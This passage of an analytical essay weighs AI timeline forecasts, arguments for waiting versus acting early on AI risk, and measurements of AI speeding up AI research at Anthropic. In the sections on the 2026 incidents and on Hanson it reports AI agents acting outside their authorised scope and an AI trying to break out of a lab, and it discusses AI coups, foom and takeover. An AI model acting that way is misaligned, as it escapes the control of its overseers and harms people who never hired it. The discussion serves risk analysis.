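Ord's planning argument requires only uncertainty about the date. Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks AI will probably take decades to automate remote work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put the median date for full automation about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from such work. He then asked when the chipmaker Nvidia would have that much revenue, as a rough sign that AI could do all of that work. It would take seven or eight years if Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, but about 250 years if the company kept adding about $20 billion to its annual revenue every quarter. Erdil thought the most plausible path lay in between, with the growth rate falling by around 30% each time revenue doubles.

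Growing from $150 billion to $19 trillion takes about seven doublings. If each takes a year, that is seven years, but if the first takes a year and growth then slows by 30% after every doubling, it takes about 26 years. Erdil's precedent for such a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

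He also expected AI to need about as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips combined could do about 4 × 10²¹, as much as only four million brains. If prices keep falling at the same rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, total computing power in 20 years would be about ten times that of all human brains.

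Recursive self-improvement could overturn this forecast by making AI much more efficient. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He argued that research involves far more than writing code, that experiments need chips, and that many important ideas work only at large scale. He called these arguments "not very strong" and thought such a speed-up would be about as likely as not if they failed.

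Revenue is a doubtful guide to seed AI in particular, because a company could automate its own research long before it sold enough AI to replace every remote worker. Erdil's 30% chance of full automation within ten years is also enough reason to hedge against early dates. But it means even a ten-year project would have about a 70% chance of finishing before full automation.

### Slow effects from fast progress

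The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI would take decades to transform society even if the technology advanced quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to shape the results.

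They divide this process into stages. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Companies turned them into code editors, which let individuals make simple apps, and this could eventually lead people to expect software tailored to each of them. Each stage takes time, especially when organisations and laws have to change. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everybody can see the drawbacks. In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said that he expected AI's effects to unfold over decades, not months or years.

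Since nobody can predict most of these effects, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they suggest helping hospitals, schools and power grids to find their security flaws before attackers do, screening orders for synthetic biology, and tracking dangerous materials. Such measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI, and they fit Ord's broad timelines well because they are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

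Kapoor and Narayanan think it would be much harder to stop the spread of dangerous AI than of nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. MIRI's proposed treaty treats advanced chips as that bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that chip controls gain a few months at most, because companies soon release models almost as capable as the best. This is a strong objection to export controls alone, but a weaker one to a treaty that would also stop companies from training and releasing those models.

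They also admit that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to harm it. For this reason, they call investment in resilience urgent. The part of their argument about decades mainly concerns jobs and the economy.

### The reply, and what changed in 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

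The two sides read the evidence on adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. They also cited a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from cautious institutions, while the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan is very different from letting it choose the treatment, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's better example is AI companies, which already use their own models and face little regulation. Seed AI could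 begin with adoption by the people who build it.

They also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars have to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how inefficiently current AIs learn. The teenagers' example shows that AIs could learn from less real-world experience, but it doesn't show when they will.

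The positions are almost reversed on preparing for distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be futile to plan for whatever follows the world they describe, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project argues that early action can be worthwhile even if a crisis is 25 to 200 years away, noting that people today wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics. Ord's five effects suggest that each side is right about different work. Detailed plans for AI in 2080 would probably be wrong, but skilled people and competent institutions would be useful in almost any scenario.

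Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that the response mostly talked past them. They did not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI, and they claimed their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan took a narrower position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he says in the annotated slides that he is not losing sleep over self-improvement.

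This concession is significant because the 2025 version gave people a reason to expect gradual change even if seed AI arrived. The 2026 version doesn't settle whether change would be gradual in that case, so it can't reassure someone who thinks seed AI is likely within a few years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for recursive self-improvement as well as the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They still regard resilience as the most neglected defence and alignment as only part of what is needed.

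According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later since 2023 while Erdil's have moved earlier, though the two remain far apart. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) announced a tentative plan to update the group's timelines every quarter. Someone who works on short projects can adjust to each update, but a student halfway through a PhD or a government building a new inspectorate needs a plan that will still make sense after many updates.

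## The case for waiting

Someone who plans to leave most of the work until AI is much closer can ignore many of those updates. The economist Robin Hanson has recommended roughly this since he and Yudkowsky debated AI risk on Overcoming Bias, a blog they once shared. He restated his argument there in a 2017 essay, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. He agrees that AI will one day be a large part of the world and deserve a lot of thought, but he doubts that society should spend heavily on its risks before the systems exist.

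### What people will know later

Hanson gave two reasons for delay in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts. People will understand the problem better later, and whatever they spend on it now, they can't spend on anything else. (Savings also grow, so waiting may pay for more research.) These reasons apply to almost any distant problem, so he thinks early work needs a special justification, such as a choice that people can influence only now.

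He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have done almost nothing useful, and founding a field to study nuclear war would have been absurd. He thinks a field is worth building only if people will need it by roughly the time it is built. In 2019, he thought AI was too far away for a field to meet this standard. But Dafoe's field of AI governance seems to have met it, since governments wanted its experts within a decade.

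Hanson also points out that engineers look for failures in specific designs. For a nuclear plant, they consider what could go wrong, including pairs of faults that might happen together, and change the design accordingly. They couldn't do this with only an abstract idea of a plant. Other dangers show up first in small accidents. A car crash kills a few people and investigators learn what went wrong, so nobody had to foresee every kind of crash before selling the first car. Hanson expects most AI problems to be like this. He allows for exceptions, such as weapons that rival countries should agree not to build, but doubts that AI will bring many dangers that people have to tackle before seeing any sign of them.

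He thinks someone has to keep checking whether the time to act has come, and he told AI Impacts that 100 people would probably be enough, or perhaps even ten. He was more concerned that AI risk took up so much of the attention of altruistic people who think about the future. He wanted to see a book with 20 chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI risk. He also feared that premature warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that the time for space colonisation has come, and he thinks few people will believe them when it does.

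### How organisations stay under control

Waiting to learn more helps only if the first mistake isn't fatal. Hanson thinks it won't be, because society already controls organisations that are more powerful, and in a sense smarter, than any individual. Outsiders rarely approve a company's decisions in advance or study its motives. If a company harms them, they can sue it, stop dealing with it, or support politicians who will restrain it. Its owners usually try to prevent trouble, because they have the most to lose.

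In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson applied this to a world where many competing companies sell AI that improves gradually. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a company might stop obeying the investors, but human managers sometimes do that too, and it is mostly the investors' problem. AIs that drive cars or fly planes could hurt bystanders, but he thinks liability insurance is enough to deal with that. He added that recent machine learning systems had similar abilities and none seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup".

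The comparison with human organisations has limits. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers, some of whom may refuse, but if copies of one AI held all the important posts, they might all refuse or all join in. Insurance is also useless against a catastrophe that kills both the insurer and its customers. In *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, one reader complains that Hanson makes his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for danger. The reader points out that people such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano don't expect progress to come in big jumps, yet still worry about AI coups.

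Competition can even make the danger worse. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark (2026) describes a mathematical model of AI companies that can stop or keep racing towards a disaster. When they have little trust in each other, they always race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, and with high trust they are very unlikely to race forever. The model assumes that racing is dangerous, so it isn't evidence that AI is. But it shows why competition might not protect anyone from a danger that all the competitors create together, even if it protects a tenant from a bad landlord.

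### Why an early date is not enough

Hanson accepts that the usual controls could fail if one AI became stronger than everyone else combined. In his description of foom, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's design, and the better AI helps the team find several more. Within hours or months, the AI is better than the rest of the world at stealing resources or at improving itself. Courts, competitors and governments might then be unable to restrain it, so safety would depend on how the team had designed it at the start. Since nobody could predict when or where this would happen, people would have to prepare now. Hanson finds this a plausible argument for early work if foom is likely, but he thinks foom is improbable.

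Hanson stresses that an early date doesn't make foom likely. AI could surpass people, arrive soon and make the world economy grow much faster without any small team overtaking everyone else. Suppose that in 2029 dozens of companies have human-level AIs that are about equally good. On Hanson's view, the early date means that those companies have to learn to control their AIs sooner, but not that everyone else has to help them. This threatens the argument for exclusive focus more than a later forecast would, because it denies that AI arriving early is any evidence that its arrival will be decisive and irreversible.

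He doubts foom because most innovation has historically consisted of many small improvements. Locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the most cited papers account for only a small share of all citations. He thinks AI will be similar because intelligence depends on many specialised abilities. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are a more direct test of this than the history of other innovations.

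The same view affects when Hanson expects AI to arrive. If AI needs a single breakthrough that could come at any time and takes 200 years on average, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, which he regards as high enough to justify doing something. If it needs thousands of small advances and researchers are only halfway there, they have almost no chance of finishing next year. In 2019, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected a transition "sometime in the next few centuries" that would last about a decade. The world economy might then double every few months instead of every 15 years. He thought a decade would be enough time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with the AIs' goals.

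Hanson conceded to AI Impacts that safety research on current techniques is more worthwhile the likelier they are to produce human-level AI within 20 years. This is consistent with his claim that an early date is not enough, and it follows from his reasons for waiting. If AI is near and will resemble existing systems, researchers already have something concrete to study. An early date is then a reason for people with the right skills to start, but not for everyone else to abandon their current work. The concession matters more now than it did in 2019, because even forecasters with longer timelines, such as Erdil, now take arrival within ten years seriously.

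### Reasons that do not need foom

In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave four reasons to work urgently on AI even if no single AI takes over the world. He drafted them in August 2017 as a reply to Hanson and published them later.

Dai thinks property rights are unlikely to survive if AIs become far more capable than people, which casts doubt on Hanson's confidence in the law. He also expects an AI that reliably keeps human values to be much harder to design and more expensive to run than one that doesn't. If companies release the cheaper kind first, competition may keep the safer kind from ever catching up.

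Even if the law holds up, AIs may gain control of the economy at a pace that is slow by their standards but fast by ours. If people's share of the world's wealth halved every two years, it would be about 0.1% after 20 years, and every transaction could be legal. Superintelligent AIs might also use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and value. Dai wrote that he didn't know how to protect his own mind without an equally capable AI on his side.

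These are plausible ways for AI to go badly without foom, but they justify starting now only if the work will take a long time or the warning will be short. Hanson answered Dai in the comments that waiting makes sense even if change is fast, as long as people get enough warning and can move resources quickly. He thought solving such a problem depended mainly on total resources, not on time. One commenter replied that 50 Einsteins wouldn't have invented general relativity 50 times as fast, which is Ord's point about serial depth. Another guessed that a software team's output grows with the logarithm of its size, in which case going from 10 programmers to 100 only doubles it. Dai thought the safest approaches might depend on philosophical problems that could take a century to solve. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much.

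Dai's reply about resources seems stronger. A donor can save money for later, but a researcher who doesn't work on AI safety today doesn't add a researcher in the future. Hanson's advice to wait therefore suits donors better than researchers. But Dai also expected plenty of funding once the warning signs were clear, so saved money might only add to a large pool with too few qualified people to fund.

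Another commenter argued for working on foom even if it is only as likely as gradual progress, because gradual progress would give later funders time to respond. The argument can hold even if foom is much less likely. Suppose foom has a 5% chance, gradual AI would attract 50 times as much funding, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total funding for that scenario. A dollar for foom is then worth 5% of 50, or 2.5, while a dollar for gradual AI is worth 0.95. Hanson doesn't object to groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. But each extra dollar achieves less as funding for foom grows, so the argument supports having a minority specialise in foom more than it supports an all-out effort.

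Hanson's confidence that people can safely wait relied heavily on his expectation that advanced AI is a long way off, though he doesn't think an early date is enough to justify a large effort. When Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20, Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them.

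### Waiting for an alarm

Waiting works only if people can tell when to stop. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they won't be able to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though he thinks it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

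He expected many signs that advanced AI was coming, but none that people would generally accept as a warning. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought, and they could interpret any later achievement the same way. Experts could also badly overestimate how far away a technology was. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

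Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he admits that people who say a technology is decades away are sometimes right. Early aeroplanes surprised people but did little damage, and engineers could make flying safer by studying crashes, whereas the atomic bomb destroyed a city three weeks after its first test. Missing the warning signs is therefore most dangerous if the first version of a technology is already very powerful, so the argument again depends on how suddenly AI will improve.

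Hanson proposes instead that experts track the problems AI still can't solve and tell others to start preparing when the list becomes short enough. Yudkowsky had already objected to proposals of this kind, saying that nobody had named a convincing signal and explained how much time it would leave, and that if someone did, the next person would propose a different one. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* supports him, noting that AI has mastered chess, Go and other tasks once seen as signs of imminent AGI, without most people drawing that conclusion. A foundation could still choose its own signal and act on it alone. But a plan for society to move a large amount of money and talent at the last minute requires many people to respond to the same signal.

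If early research is worth a tenth as much as later research, which is close to Ord's guess, waiting is better as long as the chance of getting a usable warning is above 10%. This low threshold makes Hanson's position stronger than it first appears. But the warning has to come early enough for the later research to be possible. If the work needs ten years of consecutive steps, a three-year warning is nearly useless, however much money is available.

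Yudkowsky also doubted that people who say "later" mean it. He had seen would-be donors to his institute promise to give next year, then make the same promise a year later. He advised anyone who planned to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety scheme they could, then publish it. This would take someone following Hanson's advice very little time and make it harder to put off the work forever.

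### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training and evaluations. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* would classify most of these incidents as warning shots, and gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a lab. A fire alarm would be a sign that people widely agree means AGI is near.

The incidents fit Hanson's expectations in some ways. AIs that were far from all-powerful showed a serious problem, and companies noticed and stopped some of what they were doing. Hanson has always said that safety work becomes most productive once there are actual failures to study, and researchers now have some. On this reading, people who saved their money in 2017 can now spend it on a problem they understand much better.

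But the warnings may have come late. AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, by the company's own count. If that share keeps rising quickly, a student who starts a PhD in response to the incidents may finish after AI has taken over most of the research. Donors who waited would then have to hire people whose training earlier donors had funded. The incidents also weaken Hanson's comparison with a company that loses control of its managers, because an agent that leaves its authorised scope can harm people who never hired it.

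The response was also partial, since the companies decided for themselves what to pause and other work continued. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. But he also wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AIs. A warning about dangerous AI can therefore become a reason to build more powerful AI sooner. Nobody in Hanson's examples responds this way. The taxi firm replaces its AI, and investors or governments cut off outside supplies to an AI that has taken over a company or an army, though Hanson admits that such an AI might do substantial damage first.

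Some calls for restraint came before the worst of these warnings, the incidents of July. Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Anthropic had by early June called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Clark also describes a 2026 statement signed by staff at leading AI companies, including chief scientists at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It warns that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In 2017, Yudkowsky wrongly expected prestigious heads of AI labs to keep mocking such fears until the very end, though he was right that some experts would still disagree, as Narayanan does.

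Hanson also still opposes drastic action. *This time is always different* (2026) argues that regions that blocked big changes have on average suffered for it, and in the comments on Overcoming Bias he gave nuclear energy as an example. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, and expects them to inherit many human values but also to disagree with humans and win conflicts with them. He would use legal liability to deter the worst outcomes, but he thinks a committee able to enforce a global pause would be frighteningly powerful and would probably never lift it. When a reader suggested that he now expected AGI much sooner, he replied that he had said nothing about timescales.

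He also argues that people would learn little during a pause because they learn about AI mainly by using it. This is a stronger objection to stopping all use of AI than to what the companies did in 2026, since researchers can study existing models while the training of new ones stops. Another reader noted that Hanson's historical evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, so it may be weak evidence about a global pause.

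The staff statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. Some of these tools don't depend on knowing what future AIs will look like. Inspectors can learn to count chips, and governments can negotiate access to data centres, before anyone knows which algorithms will run there. If governments wait for a clearer warning, they may not have the tools ready when it comes.

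## How soon seed AI may come and whether it would run away

Nobody knows when seed AI will arrive, so governments could have a year or several decades to build those tools. Forecasters disagree about the date partly because they use different thresholds.

### Current forecasts

Ord's forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The version of Kokotajlo's forecast that Ord discusses is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

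In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

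*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Its main threshold is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is the threshold closest to seed AI, because an AI that can do all of a company's research can also design its own successor.

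| Forecast | Date | Threshold | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% by about 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord | March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 10% by 2027, 27% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 90% only after 2050 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
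| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down much |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |

The experts' median of 2050 conflicts less with the earlier dates than it appears to. Most of the panel might not agree that AGI exists until some time after a company builds it, and to count as AGI, the AI also has to be fairly cheap. A company could automate its own research years before AI outperformed good lawyers, accountants and architects at a reasonable price. But the experts still expect much slower progress than Kokotajlo's group does. Multiplying their 80% by their 25% gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this is rough because the two figures are medians of separate answers. The superforecasters,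 who were chosen for their forecasting records, mostly agree with the experts, with a median year of 2047.

Ord shows how wide Kokotajlo's distribution is by dividing it into American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. According to a comment on Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed earlier answers from the institute's experts to many questions about AI. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to believe would therefore remove only about half of the spread.

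### The record of AI prediction

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI for decades, mostly badly. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed several famous predictions in 2014 and concluded that expert judgement about AI dates was poor. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected 95 dated predictions. More than a third put AI roughly 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. Singularitarians have missed dates too. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recalls that Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the idea of a Singularity, predicted in 1993 that superhuman, self-improving machines would be possible within thirty years.

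Current forecasters have better evidence than Vinge had, since they can measure what AIs do and how quickly that changes. They also revise their forecasts in public. FutureSearch tracked several of the forecasters it considers best, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. But big revisions are also a reason to doubt the forecasts. Within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. At least one of those forecasts was badly wrong, and the site's users couldn't know which.

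80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years. This trend is not a reason to expect the next revision to go the same way, or to shorten timelines further in advance. If a forecaster can already see that next year's evidence will make her expect AI sooner, she should expect it sooner now. The article concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, and that together they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

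Experts have also underestimated progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI, measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the AI can complete at a given success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel could also be underestimating progress over the next 20 years, although one surprising model is limited evidence of that.

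### Measuring the speed-up

Time horizons show that AIs are improving quickly, but they are hard to convert into a date for seed AI because the date depends on assumptions that the measurements can't settle. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The growth rate matters too. If a three-hour horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a month of human work in about two years and a year of human work in about three. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon will reach a year of work in only about 25 months.

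A more direct approach is to ask how much AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of its research done by AI, which doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the tasks, and those tasks were never holding up the rest, progress may barely change.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a private version, read by METR, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company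 was to its own threshold.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) argued that a staff survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the newer models, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

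The most thorough measurement so far came out on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

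METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

The doubling is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's older scores understated what its models could do, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists two more of METR's own caveats: the index relies on tasks that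 are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the doubling less impressive.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable motive, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

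### Why twelve times as productive may mean twice as fast

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with a previous model. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and individual productivity differs from a company's pace.

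Even if the staff are right about their own work, the company might only move about twice as fast. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes only the coding 12 times faster. The coding now takes less than two hours, but the week's work still takes almost 22, so she gets through it 1.85 times as fast. One reader commenting on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa works out that if non-coding work takes half the time and the two kinds of work have to go together in fixed proportions, no improvement in coding can more than double output. Another reader describes testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

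The same arithmetic allows a sudden jump later. If AI also learns to do the other 20 hours of work 12 times as fast, the researcher's pace goes from 1.85 times normal to 12 times. A company could see modest gains for years, then very large ones soon after AI takes over the last few kinds of work. At Anthropic, people still use AI mostly as an assistant. McCandlish notes that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR sees some signs that it will soon contribute more without help.

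Other companies describe something similar. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also reports that in November OpenAI rated a new model "High" for AI self-improvement. Neither statement comes with a measurement like METR's, and executives raising money for AI have an incentive to describe it as accelerating.

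### From a faster pace to a date

In August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered a simple way to turn such figures into a forecast. They estimated how much AI speeds up software engineers, then how long the speed-up would take to reach the level of an "automated coder", at which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder required a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

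The date is sensitive to estimates of the current speed-up and how fast it is growing. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19. At the same rate this takes 33 months, so the date moves to spring 2029. If the original speed-up was right but the gain doubles every three and a half months, the date is late 2027. METR believed its study underestimated the speed-up, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, however, probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

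AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little, but the group then concluded from METR's report that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Before that, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

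Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways. Continuing the recent improvement in AIs' "research taste" (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even if progress doesn't accelerate further. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, while extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, so most of the dates would change if Anthropic's data are misleading or METR misread them.

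METR's result was also unlikely under the group's own model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Someone who believed that 4% should not accept the new figure straight away. Suppose METR would report such a result 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability that the speed-up is real then rises from 4% to 20%. Anyone who goes much higher than that has to decide that the old model was badly overconfident. That may be right, but the group admits that its attempts to explain the error are preliminary.

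The blogger TheZvi draws the opposite lesson in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks people should have changed their minds before METR's report. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, whereas the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody tried to slow down, TheZvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

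Christiano, whose earlier forecasts Hanson had dismissed, has also become much more concerned and now expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable comparison, since a computer can check a proof in minutes, while finding out whether an idea works in a large training run may require paying for one.

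### What running away requires

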